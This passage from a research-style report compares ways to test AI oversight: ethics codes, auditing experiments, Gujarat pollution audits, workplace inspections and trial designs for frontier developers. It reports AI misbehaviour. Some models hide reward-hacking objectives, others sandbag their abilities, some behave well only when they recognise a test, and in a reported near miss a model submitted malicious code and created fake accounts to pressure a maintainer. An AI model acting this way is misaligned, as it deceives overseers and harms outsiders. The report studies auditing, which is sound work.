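Of the engineers with a datasheet, 64% raised an issue unprompted, compared with 33% of those without one. The difference is large, but if datasheets had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 22% of the time. Boyd also classified the engineers' remarks while watching screen recordings that could show who had a datasheet. Having a second person classify the remarks from transcripts with any mention of the datasheet removed would have been a useful check.

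Every engineer without a datasheet eventually raised an ethical issue, so these engineers could recognise the problems when someone asked. The one engineer who never raised an issue had been given a datasheet but hadn't read it. If datasheets helped, they did so by bringing the problems to mind while the engineers were still making plans. This could be valuable at a company where nobody asks about ethical issues.

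Boyd's datasheet was unusually helpful because it stated that the photographs came from a website whose users were mostly white and male. Developers who document their own data may not know about such a problem or may prefer not to mention it. But only four of the seven engineers who raised an issue unprompted were reading the datasheet at the time, so they weren't all simply repeating it.

### Telling programmers they are responsible

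A larger experiment did find a clear effect on what programmers say they will do. In *'It wasn't me'* (2024), Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons randomly assigned 263 programmers in the United States to read one of two short texts. One said that leading experts considered programmers responsible for reducing bias in AI, and the other said that experts considered others responsible, such as governments, lawyers and managers. The programmers then rated their agreement with statements such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups".

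The programmers' intention to correct bias, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 5.36 after the first text and 4.72 after the second. The difference came mainly from programmers less committed to equality between social groups, since the others intended to correct bias whichever text they read.

Román Almánzar and colleagues had no group that read a neutral text, so the whole gap could come from people taking the second text as permission not to bother. If so, a company that told its programmers they were responsible might see no improvement over saying nothing. McNamara and colleagues had the opposite problem, because both of their groups read that ethics mattered. The choice of control group may explain why only one experiment found an effect, although Román Almánzar and colleagues also had more statistical power because they used a larger sample and averaged their score over nine statements.

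Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. The survey took about five minutes, so they rated their intentions shortly after reading what experts supposedly thought. Any effect on those intentions might disappear within a day, and the study didn't follow up with participants.

### Auditors who search for a planted flaw

A clean audit report can mean either that there was nothing to find or that the auditors missed something. Experiments on auditors can remove this ambiguity, because researchers who plant a flaw know it is there.

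Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a blind auditing experiment in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the way its training rewarded it, and to conceal this objective. Four teams with different access to the model then searched for the objective without knowing what it was. Three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The experiment showed that auditors can sometimes find an objective that a model has learned to hide.

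The result is much weaker evidence of how often auditors would succeed. With four teams, even a true success rate of 30% would produce three or more successes about 8% of the time. With so few teams, differences in access are also hard to separate from differences in skill. The experiment had no harmless model for comparison, so it could not measure how often teams would report a hidden objective that wasn't there.

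The UK AI Security Institute later ran a test that did include harmless models. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues gave an auditing team five models, two of which hid some of their abilities during tests. Another team had prepared the models and was trying to fool the auditors. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one of the two deceptive models and wrongly classified all three harmless ones as deceptive. After another 80 hours with greater access, they got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would give 2.5 right answers on average, but one or none about 19% of the time, so five models are too few to show that the auditors did worse than guessing. Taylor and colleagues say they can't offer statistical guarantees.

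False accusations matter more outside the laboratory, where flawed models may be a small minority. Suppose an auditor catches 80% of deceptive models and wrongly accuses 20% of harmless ones. If half the models are deceptive, 80% of the auditor's accusations are correct, but if only one in 20 is deceptive, about 17% of them are correct. A regulator who acted on every accusation in the second case would usually punish a developer whose model was harmless, even though the auditor is equally skilled in both cases.

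### The same auditor with and without a tool

Human auditors can take each test only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this by using an AI agent as the auditor. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, starting afresh each time.

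The auditing agent remembers nothing from its earlier attempts, so researchers can have it audit the same model with a tool and then without it. This comes unusually close to solving Holland's problem that nobody can observe the same case both with and without a measure. The agent's performance still varies from run to run, so the researchers repeated each test and compared averages.

With ordinary conversation alone, the agent identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another AI model to write many varied text openings and showing the agent how the model under audit continued them. A tool that altered the model's internal workings to make it more honest lowered the rate to 22.3%, because it often led models to report faults they didn't have, which misled the agent.

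Sometimes a tool failed because the agent didn't use it. One version of the best tool required the agent to write the openings itself, and in two thirds of runs the agent never tried it. The engineers in Cowgill's experiment also ignored most of the technical guidance. In both experiments, offering something useful helped much less than its usefulness would suggest.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the models not to confess it. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. It succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on models that had learned from example conversations and received the stronger kind. On these harder models, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage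 points. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest models, so testing it only on those would greatly overestimate how well it works on others.

Running the agent more often would not fix this, because repeated runs only make the success rate for these 56 models more precise. The main results would still cover only 14 behaviours and one underlying model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a flaw that develops during ordinary training. The agent could also make ten guesses per run and was told that there was something to find. But it ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable auditor might use the tools better.

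### What the artificial settings leave out

These settings leave out parts of working life, which can make a measure look more or less effective than it is. A participant risks nothing by answering a questionnaire ethically, whereas refusing to build something at work might delay a launch or anger a manager, so the experiment could overstate a measure's effect. But an employee who wants to refuse an order can also point to an ethics code for support. McNamara's experiment could not have detected this benefit, because its participants had no manager to refuse.

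The homework exercise counted toward students' grades, and the grading rewarded fairness more reliably than a company might. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua wrote in their registration that they graded programs on a representative group of people, even if the student had trained the program on skewed data. Correcting the skew could therefore earn a student a better grade. A company that tests its software on more of the same skewed data might find that the correction makes the software look less accurate. Its engineers would then have less reason to follow the guidance than the students, most of whom still didn't follow it.

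A failure in an artificial setting can be more informative than a success. A measure that fails under conditions easier than those in practice will probably fail in practice too, whereas a success may be due to the easier conditions. The sandbagging experiment is harder to interpret this way because only some of its conditions were favourable. The auditors had direct access to the models and a clear question to answer, but their opponents had built the models to defeat them, which most developers presumably don't do.

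Planted flaws test whether auditors can find a problem, but not whether they will report it. The auditors in these experiments had nothing to gain from a clean result. Under New York's hiring law, the employer chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor who reports too many problems may lose the next contract. Researchers have studied this conflict of interest in field trials of auditors in other industries. Experiments with planted flaws could measure some of its effect if auditors came across the flaws during ordinary paid work and didn't know they were being tested.

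## Randomised evidence on audits and inspections in other industries

In pollution control and workplace safety, regulators have sometimes chosen at random which companies face a stricter audit or an extra inspection. These trials involve real companies, penalties and auditors' fees, so they are much less artificial than studies that use homework exercises or planted flaws. But factories differ from AI developers in ways that affect how far the results apply to AI.

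### Auditors who work for the polluter

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited in three seasons of the year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the state's pollution control board. The board could decertify auditors who filed false reports, but it rarely looked closely at the reports because it didn't trust them.

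In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Most plants in the study were textile factories, where a proper audit would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

To check the reports, the researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat the measurements unannounced. Auditors had reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but 59% were over it in the repeat measurements. Auditors had also reported 73% of plants as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with 19% in the repeat measurements.

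Some of this gap could be real, because plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their cleaning equipment that day. But emissions vary too much for careful management to keep so many plants just under the limit. The 59% figure may not hold exactly for all plants under the old system, because the researchers gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the new one.

### The Gujarat trial

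The researchers and the board tested a new system on 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system for two years and left the other 240 under the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant pays whatever it negotiates | A central fund pays a flat 45,000 rupees |
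| Repeat measurements | None that affect the auditor | A random 20% of readings, unannounced |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees per audit |

To set the accuracy pay, the researchers compared auditors' readings with the repeat ones:

Error = (auditor's reading − repeat reading) / standard deviation of repeat readings

The standard deviation measures how much readings vary, and dividing by it puts different pollutants on one scale. The researchers averaged the errors across pollutants. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

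Auditors reported much more honestly under the new system. Under the old one, the share of readings they reported as within the limits was 29 percentage points higher than the share found by repeat measurements. The new system cut this gap by 23 points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, as auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

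Better auditors signing up for the new system can't explain the whole result. Nine audit firms worked under both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one.

### Did the plants pollute less?

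About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves, including at plants that had never submitted an audit. The trial is unusually informative because it measured the audit reform's effect on pollution, the harm that the audits are meant to reduce.

Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, but the fall in air pollution was small and could easily have been due to chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* describes the result as a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which makes the evidence on air sound stronger than it is.

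The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. For one common measure of water pollution, a fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit. A plant that started at 190 would still be at more than four times the limit. The plants were responding sensibly to the penalties. The board threatened to close plants or cut off their power in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

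A few very high readings at plants under the old system also account for part of the effect. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated effect fell from 0.21 to 0.11, which was only just statistically significant. They think the high readings were genuine, because the same plants had polluted heavily before. The reform probably reduced pollution, but the trial is much stronger evidence that it made reporting more honest.

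### Why nobody knows which part worked

Each plant got either the whole package or none of it, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. Testing every combination of the four parts would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too small for useful estimates. Some parts might also do nothing alone. With a flat fee, a plant that could still choose its auditor could pick a lenient one, and an auditor who faced no checks could keep the higher fee and report as before.

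The pay for accuracy is a partial exception because it started a year after the other three parts. Auditors under the new system already reported more pollution in the first year, so those three parts had some effect without it. Reported pollution then jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy pay began. This suggests that the pay helped too, though it is only a before-and-after comparison.

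Another experiment with the same regulator suggests that more frequent inspections may achieve little by themselves. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the rate at which the regulator's own inspectors visited some plants, choosing the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The inspectors had already been concentrating on the plants they expected to be dirtiest, so many of the extra visits went to plants with less to fix. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that visits chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as random ones.

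Gujarat adopted random assignment, fixed fees and repeat measurements across the state in 2015. India's national audit rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random. But when an auditor's findings conflict with a government official's, the official's prevail, according to *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, an article on the Indian law blog Law and Other Things. The Gujarat trial doesn't show whether random assignment would work as well under those rules, since a dishonest official could overrule an honest auditor.

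### Random safety inspections in California

The effect of workplace safety inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often visit after an accident. Inspected workplaces therefore tend to have more injuries than others, and their injury rates would often fall even without an inspection, because an unusually bad year is usually followed by a more ordinary one.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's workplace safety regulator randomly chose some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. It hadn't designed this as an experiment, but researchers later used it as one. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 that had not been inspected. They matched each inspected firm with the uninspected firm in the same industry and part of the state that had the closest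 number of employees.

The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims instead of the firms' own safety logs, because inspectors often tell firms to keep fuller logs. Recorded injuries can therefore rise after a visit even if the workplace becomes safer.

Injuries fell by 9.4% after an inspection, relative to the comparison firms, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 16%. Injury costs fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed the firms, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out harm. For example, the confidence interval for sales ran from a fall of 8.4% to a rise of 8.8%.

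Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that randomisation had made the study "gold standard" evidence, but the US Department of Labor classed it as non-experimental and rated its evidence only "moderate". The researchers knew which firms the lottery had picked, but not which had been in the draw and lost. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip firms that the lottery had picked, so a few of these may have ended up in the comparison group. The matching makes the result fairly credible, since injuries had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand, but it depends on assumptions that a full record of the lottery would have made unnecessary.

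### Larger studies, smaller effects

The same researchers later studied a federal inspection programme with a better record of its lottery. It covered 13,251 workplaces with high injury rates between 2001 and 2010. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which supported the study, reports that workplaces picked for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over about four years. The p-value was 0.07, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 6% to a very slight rise. The researchers had committed to this as their main analysis in advance, so they couldn't have chosen it for its result.

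The effect of actually being inspected is larger, because inspectors visited only about 80% of the workplaces the lottery picked. Dividing 3% by 0.8 gives about 4%. But inspectors also visited 24% of the other workplaces within the next three years. A rough correction for both problems is:

3% / (0.80 − 0.24) ≈ 5%

This is only approximate because the comparison workplaces were usually inspected later. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years. The studies found effects in the same direction, but the size of the effect depends a good deal on the period and on how researchers handle the later inspections.

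Other researchers have used the programme's cutoff, the injury rate above which the federal agency targeted workplaces for inspection. Workplaces just above the cutoff are usually much like those just below it, so a sudden difference in later injuries at that point is probably due to the inspections. Li and Singleton (2019) used this method, called regression discontinuity, in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* and found that inspections reduced injuries, most clearly in manufacturing.

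The Department of Labor's *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration’s Site-Specific Targeting Program* (2016) included a randomised trial with 2,520 workplaces and a cutoff study with 7,045. The department reported no statistically significant effect in either. This doesn't contradict the other results, because a study of 2,520 workplaces could easily miss an effect that was only borderline significant in a study of 13,251.

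These studies measure the effect of one extra inspection in places where every firm already had to follow safety rules and might be inspected anyway. They don't measure what would happen if there were no inspectors. As Levine pointed out, the California study also leaves out firms that became safer because they feared a visit.

### Corporate codes of ethics

There is much more research on codes of ethics in business than on codes for AI, but most of it is weaker than the inspection studies. Kaptein and Schwartz (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, reviewed 79 empirical studies. About 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak effect, 33% found no significant effect and 14% had mixed results. One study found that a code could do harm.

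If codes had a modest effect everywhere and each study had a 35% chance of detecting it, about 35% of studies would find one, so the tally doesn't show that codes work about a third of the time. Self-selection could also produce many such findings even if codes had no effect. Kaptein and Schwartz attributed the conflicting results partly to weak data and methods, and partly to researchers meaning different things by "code" and "effective". A tally also gives equal weight to different kinds of evidence, such as a survey of managers' opinions and a count of actual violations.

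Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010), in *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, combined results from more than 30 years of research on unethical decisions at work. They found no detectable link between having a code of conduct and making fewer unethical choices, but they did find one when employers enforced the code. This fits the null result when programmers read the ACM's code, which came with no enforcement. But employers that enforce their codes may also hire more carefully or put less pressure on staff, which could explain the link.

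### Which conditions hold for AI

The Gujarat reform relied on conditions that AI regulators may not have. The last row of the table matters because plants cleaned up only where honest reports could lead to severe penalties.

| Condition in Gujarat | Hiring software | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| A quantity that someone else can measure again | Yes, if employers record applicants' sex and race | For some abilities, but not for the chance of a catastrophe |
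| An agreed limit | Only a rule of thumb | No, developers set their own thresholds |
| Many similar sites | Many employers, but they share vendors | About a dozen developers |
| A regulator able to impose the scheme | Probably, with a change in the law | Only in part |
| Auditors with the skill to measure | Yes, if they can get the data | Few, and their methods often fail |
| Penalties for bad results | Not under New York's audit law | Mostly for breaking the developer's own framework |

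Audits of hiring software could be tested in a fairly similar way. A city could assign auditors at random, pay them from a fund that employers contribute to, and have a second auditor recalculate a sample of the results from the original records. New York has no list of the employers that use these tools, but Gujarat's regulator had no definitive list of eligible plants either. The researchers started with 2,771 plants, picked out 633 that seemed eligible, and dropped the ineligible ones from both groups after randomising. A city could do the same with large employers, though randomising by vendor would be better because many employers share the same tools.

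The reform would probably make the audits more honest, but it might not make hiring fairer. Without penalties for bad results, an employer with a biased tool would have less reason to fix it than a badly polluting plant in Gujarat had to cut its emissions. Fear of discrimination lawsuits might partly make up for the lack of penalties.

The match is much worse for frontier models. The federal safety study covered 13,251 workplaces and measured an outcome that occurs every year, but its estimated effect was not quite statistically significant. With only a dozen developers and a very rare harm, researchers would have almost no chance of detecting an effect of that size.

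Repeat measurements would also catch less in AI audits than in Gujarat, where surprise visits worked because plants couldn't clean up beforehand. A second team could expose an auditor who had softened the results, but if a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, both teams will get the same misleading answer.

The regulator's position also matters. 3ie, a nonprofit that funded the Gujarat evaluation, credits the reform partly to a court order requiring the audits and to broad agreement, even among the plants and auditors, that the old system wasn't working. Frontier developers and their regulators have no such agreement. Illinois will require audits of frontier developers but will let each developer hire its own auditor, as plants did under Gujarat's old system.

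That arrangement is the best reason to think the Gujarat findings are relevant to AI. Auditors there misreported because their clients could replace them, and this incentive doesn't depend on what the auditor measures. Duflo and colleagues believe the conflict exists in every market for outside audits, though they caution that their results may not hold in other sectors. The conflict could be much stronger or weaker at frontier developers. An auditor with a public reputation has more to lose from a false report than one of dozens of small firms in Gujarat, but it also has few possible clients and would find it hard to lose one. Refusing payment, as METR does, removes only part of the conflict, because a developer can still decide who gets access next time.

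## Study designs for the oversight of frontier AI

Researchers can't simply copy the trials from factories and other workplaces, because there are so few frontier developers and no disasters to count. They can still run useful experiments on frontier oversight, but they will usually have to randomise units smaller than a company and measure outcomes that occur more often than disasters.

### Six developers and no disasters

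Suppose six developers agree to a trial in which a lottery picks three of them for a yearly outside audit. The number of possible draws is:

6! / (3! × 3!) = 20

If a lottery chooses three of six companies to be audited, the strongest possible evidence for audits is that each audited company has fewer incidents than any of the other three. But even if audits do nothing, the lottery has a 1 in 20 chance of picking the three companies that would have had the fewest incidents anyway. The smallest one-sided p-value the trial can produce is therefore 0.05. A two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that audits do harm, can't go below 0.10. Collecting more data on each company wouldn't lower these limits, because they depend on the number of possible draws.

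The trial would also probably miss a real effect. Suppose audits improve every company's incident record by one standard deviation, about five times the effect on pollution in the Gujarat trial. If the records are otherwise normally distributed, the audited companies would have the three best records only about a quarter of the time. A trial with twelve developers would have 924 possible draws and could produce a p-value as low as 0.001, but nearly every frontier developer in the world would have to take part.

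A clean record is weak evidence too. Suppose developers release 100 models and none causes a severe event. The highest event rate p that is reasonably compatible with this is the one at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.03

The true rate could be as high as about 3% per release. Dividing three by the number of releases gives nearly the same answer, so developers would need about 30,000 clean releases to bring the upper limit down to one in 10,000. The calculation also assumes that all releases are equally risky, so the record is even less reassuring if new models are more dangerous than old ones.

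### Secrecy, copying and change

Developers and governments also keep much of the relevant data secret. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, but it exempts those reports from public records requests (AGORA's archived copy, *California SB 53*, 2025). From January 2027, the office will publish anonymised totals each year. Researchers won't be able to use these totals to compare audited companies with unaudited ones, because the totals won't show which companies had incidents.

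Developers may also copy each other. If audits reduce incidents by ten a year at audited companies, and unaudited companies avoid four by reading the published findings, the trial will show a benefit of only six.

A two-year trial would probably outlast the models it began with. If a developer responds to an audit by training its next model until it passes a test, that model may behave better only when it recognises a test. Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests often adequate for narrower claims, such as that a system's bias stays within a stated limit, but not for the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A trial should therefore avoid relying on outcomes that require showing a model has no hidden objective.

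### Near misses and other substitutes

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't. The UK AI Security Institute had one in July 2026 while testing how well Anthropic's model Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. In the most serious run, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

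Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes AISI's count of 19 such actions in 122 runs, which covered two exercises and included other models. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm.

Events this common are much easier to study than disasters. If a safeguard halved a rate of nine in 43, researchers would need about 190 runs with it and 190 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The earlier example of rare accidents required 4,700 firms per group. But the institute tested under deliberately permissive conditions, so near misses are probably rarer in ordinary use.

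Near misses are a good substitute for disasters as evidence only if the two share causes and the governance measure affects both. Cutting off internet access during tests would have prevented the July incident, but it would not stop a customer from using a released model to design a weapon.

Researchers who count near misses also have to decide how close to harm an event must come to qualify. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. All eight often investigated outsiders as possible targets, so counting investigations would hardly separate safe models from dangerous ones. Two models never tried to deliver malicious code, and two others tried in 1% of runs or fewer. An intermediate step, such as building and testing an attack on an outsider, may be common enough to count and serious enough to matter.

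The number of flaws found after release is a closer measure of the harms people care about, but it also depends on how many people use a model and how hard they look for flaws. To control for this, researchers could pay the same team to spend the same number of hours testing each release. They could also measure how long a developer takes to correct a flaw after learning of it. This measure must include flaws that are still open when the study ends, or a company that never fixes its worst flaws will appear to fix flaws quickly.

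Researchers could also measure whether oversight changes companies' release decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. To find out whether an outside review causes such a change, researchers could ask executives to seal a record of their release decision and planned safeguards before the reviewers report. They could then compare that record with what the company did.

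### When better oversight finds more incidents

Improved detection can make a successful measure look harmful, as in this invented example:

| | Before outside review | After outside review |
|---|---|---|
| Actual near misses | 100 | 60 |
| Share that staff detect | 20% | 50% |
| Reported near misses | 20 | 30 |

Reports of near misses can rise by half even when near misses fall by 40%. Researchers can avoid mistaking more reports for more near misses by searching the old and new logs in the same way. Anthropic has done a search on the necessary scale. After learning of four incidents in its cybersecurity tests, it used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no other cases as severe. If companies kept their logs, running the same scanner over each year's logs would give comparable counts.

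A count of only the incidents that developers must report by law would leave out most near misses. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic damage, though it also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. The July incident probably wouldn't have qualified, because nobody was hurt and the model was deceiving outsiders.

A count can also lose its meaning when people have a reason to improve it (Goodhart's law). If a regulator praises companies with few near misses, their staff may start recording near misses as ordinary software bugs. If it rewards quick corrections, a developer may block the exact request in a complaint and close the case, even though a slightly different request still works. Developers might even train a model against the monitor that counts violations, and so teach the model to avoid detection. It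 would help to have outsiders classify a random sample of the logs, and to measure at least one outcome that isn't used as a target.

### Randomising releases inside one company

A large developer might launch 40 model updates and new features in a year. A lottery could pick 20 of them for outside review before launch, while the other 20 get only the developer's usual checks. A separate team that doesn't know which releases were in which group would then search all 40 for serious flaws during their first 90 days.

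Forty releases can be divided into two equal groups in about 138 billion ways, so the number of possible draws no longer limits how small the p-value can be. The trial would still be small. If half the releases normally have a serious flaw, outside review would have to reduce that share to about 12% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Pairing similar releases before the lottery, and scoring how serious each flaw is instead of only whether there is one, would improve that chance.

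The main weakness of randomly choosing which releases to review is that engineers learn from the reviews. If reviewers criticise one release in March, its engineers may avoid the same mistake in an unreviewed release in April, which makes review look less useful than it is. Randomising teams instead of releases reduces this problem but leaves fewer units to compare. With either design, the result applies to only one company. The company should also review all of its most dangerous releases and exclude them from the randomisation.

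### Starting in a random order

Companies may be more willing to join a trial if all of them eventually get the measure. Suppose six developers agree to host outside reviewers, with one starting every two months in an order set by lottery. In each two-month period, researchers compare the developers that have started with those still waiting. This keeps changes that affect the whole industry equally, such as a new hacking technique, from being mistaken for effects of the reviews.

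Six developers can start in 720 different orders, so the smallest possible p-value falls from 0.05 to about 0.001. But the trial still has only six companies, which may differ a great deal, and lowering the minimum p-value doesn't make a small effect easier to detect.

This design needs an outcome that responds within weeks, such as the time developers take to fix reported flaws. If reviewers mainly affect how a company trains its next model, most of the benefit will arrive too late for the comparison. The last developer in the order also has ten months to prepare for its reviewers, so it may improve before they arrive.

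### Assigning auditors by lottery

Illinois will require yearly audits of large frontier developers, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as one, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill text in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a developer from tying an auditor's pay to the results. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose another the following year.

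A randomized trial could test whether auditors report more faults when the regulator assigns them and a central fund pays them than when the developer hires them. Each developer's audit would have six parts, such as the security of model weights and incident reporting. Three parts, chosen at random, would go to the assigned auditor and the other three to the developer's own auditor, so each developer would serve as its own comparison. Twelve developers would provide 72 parts. A third team would later re-examine every part, and the outcome would be the share of confirmed faults in each part that the first auditor had reported.

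The developer's own auditor may be more careful than usual if it knows that an assigned auditor is working alongside it and that someone will check the results. The trial would then understate the benefit of assigning auditors. Few firms have the necessary skills, so the same firm might work for a developer on one part of its audit and for the regulator on another, and would still want to please the developer.

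New York has some of what such a scheme would need. Large developers there will pay pro rata charges to fund the office that regulates them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, and a state could collect auditors' fees in the same way. A bill in the New York State Senate would have a state office accredit outside verifiers, giving the state a list from which to choose at random.

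### Planted faults and second teams

Researchers can test auditors' skill directly by planting faults for them to find. Anthropic did this in its blind auditing experiment, and researchers can also do it during real audits. With the company's permission, they might hide 20 harmless faults in its systems, such as a gap in the activity logs or a test account with permissions it shouldn't have. They would choose at random which systems get a fault and leave the others untouched for comparison.

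If auditors find 14 of 20 planted faults, their detection rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. Assigning auditors at random to different tools or levels of access would show which tools or levels improve detection. But planted faults may be easier or harder to find than real ones. An auditor who is good at finding misconfigured accounts may still miss a model that hides its abilities.

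Researchers can also estimate how many real faults auditors missed by sending in two teams that don't communicate. Suppose the first team finds 12 flaws and the second finds 10, of which six are the same. The second team found half of the flaws on the first team's list. If it also found half of all the flaws that exist, its 10 flaws are half of the total:

Total flaws ≈ (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

Together the teams found 16 different flaws (12 + 10 − 6). The overlap suggests a total of about 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6), which leaves about four that neither team found. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by sampling a population twice and counting how many animals they catch both times. With numbers this small, the total number of flaws could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to about 25.

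The estimate assumes that a flaw found by one team is no more likely than any other flaw to be found by the second team. In practice, some flaws are easier for everyone to find. If the six shared flaws were all obvious, the teams had no overlap among the harder ones, and many more than four could remain undiscovered. Using teams with different methods helps because they are less likely to miss the same flaws.

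Researchers could turn this into a study of oversight by using a lottery to choose which systems get a second team. They could then compare how many serious flaws users encounter after release in systems with one team and in systems with two.

### Thresholds and start dates in the law

Laws can create comparisons without an experiment. Each of the following laws applies above a threshold. Thresholds for computing power are measured by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

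| Law | Threshold | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations for models presumed to pose systemic risk | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Audits from January 2028 |

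In California, every company that trains a model above the computing threshold must report critical incidents, but only those above the revenue threshold must publish and follow a safety framework. Researchers could therefore use the regression discontinuity method from the workplace safety studies to compare a company that earned $480 million last year with one that earned $520 million. But those studies had thousands of workplaces, while there may be no AI company within $50 million of the revenue threshold, and one is unlikely to stay that close for long because AI companies' revenue can grow so quickly.

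The computing threshold has a different weakness, because developers choose how much computing power to use. A developer that stops just below 10²⁶ operations may be avoiding the law, and could differ in other ways from one that goes just above it. If researchers see many models slightly below the threshold and few slightly above, they should distrust the comparison. The threshold may also change, since California must review its definitions every year from 2027.

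The state laws' different start dates are less useful for comparison than they look, because a frontier developer usually releases the same model in every state. Employers in New York City and Boston, by contrast, hire in different places and could serve as comparison groups for each other. New York's amended law also adopted California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes, so when it takes effect it will mostly cover companies that California already regulates. If a company writes one framework for all the states, researchers will have no separate New York and California versions to compare.

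The clearest difference between the three state laws is that only Illinois requires audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that California and New York do not. But the requirement will apply to all existing large developers from the same day, so researchers can only compare those developers before and after that date. Companies that qualify later will be newer and smaller, so they will differ from existing developers in more than their start date.

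A developer's less powerful models might be a better comparison group. The laws require frameworks only for models above the computing threshold, so researchers could examine whether the developer's fixes speed up more for those models than for the ones below it. But the same staff may work on both and carry over what they learn.

The laws' effects may also be small. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of these laws, found that the states passed modest measures that matched what the industry was already doing, while stronger proposals failed. A federal law could also end the comparison between states. A draft from June 2026 closely follows the state laws, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes whether federal rules should override them as a sensitive question.

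The effect of New York's law on how quickly developers report critical incidents should be easier to measure. California gives developers 15 days to report, while New York will give them 72 hours, so reporting times should fall sharply in 2027 if developers comply. Only officials will be able to check this, because the individual reports are confidential. Faster reporting also won't show that incidents have become rarer.

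### Predictions made in advance

When no good comparison group exists, researchers can at least record predictions before a law takes effect. During 2027, supporters and critics of the Illinois audits could each give the probability of specific results, such as three or more developers admitting a material departure from their frameworks in the first year. Researchers would then compare the predictions with what happens.

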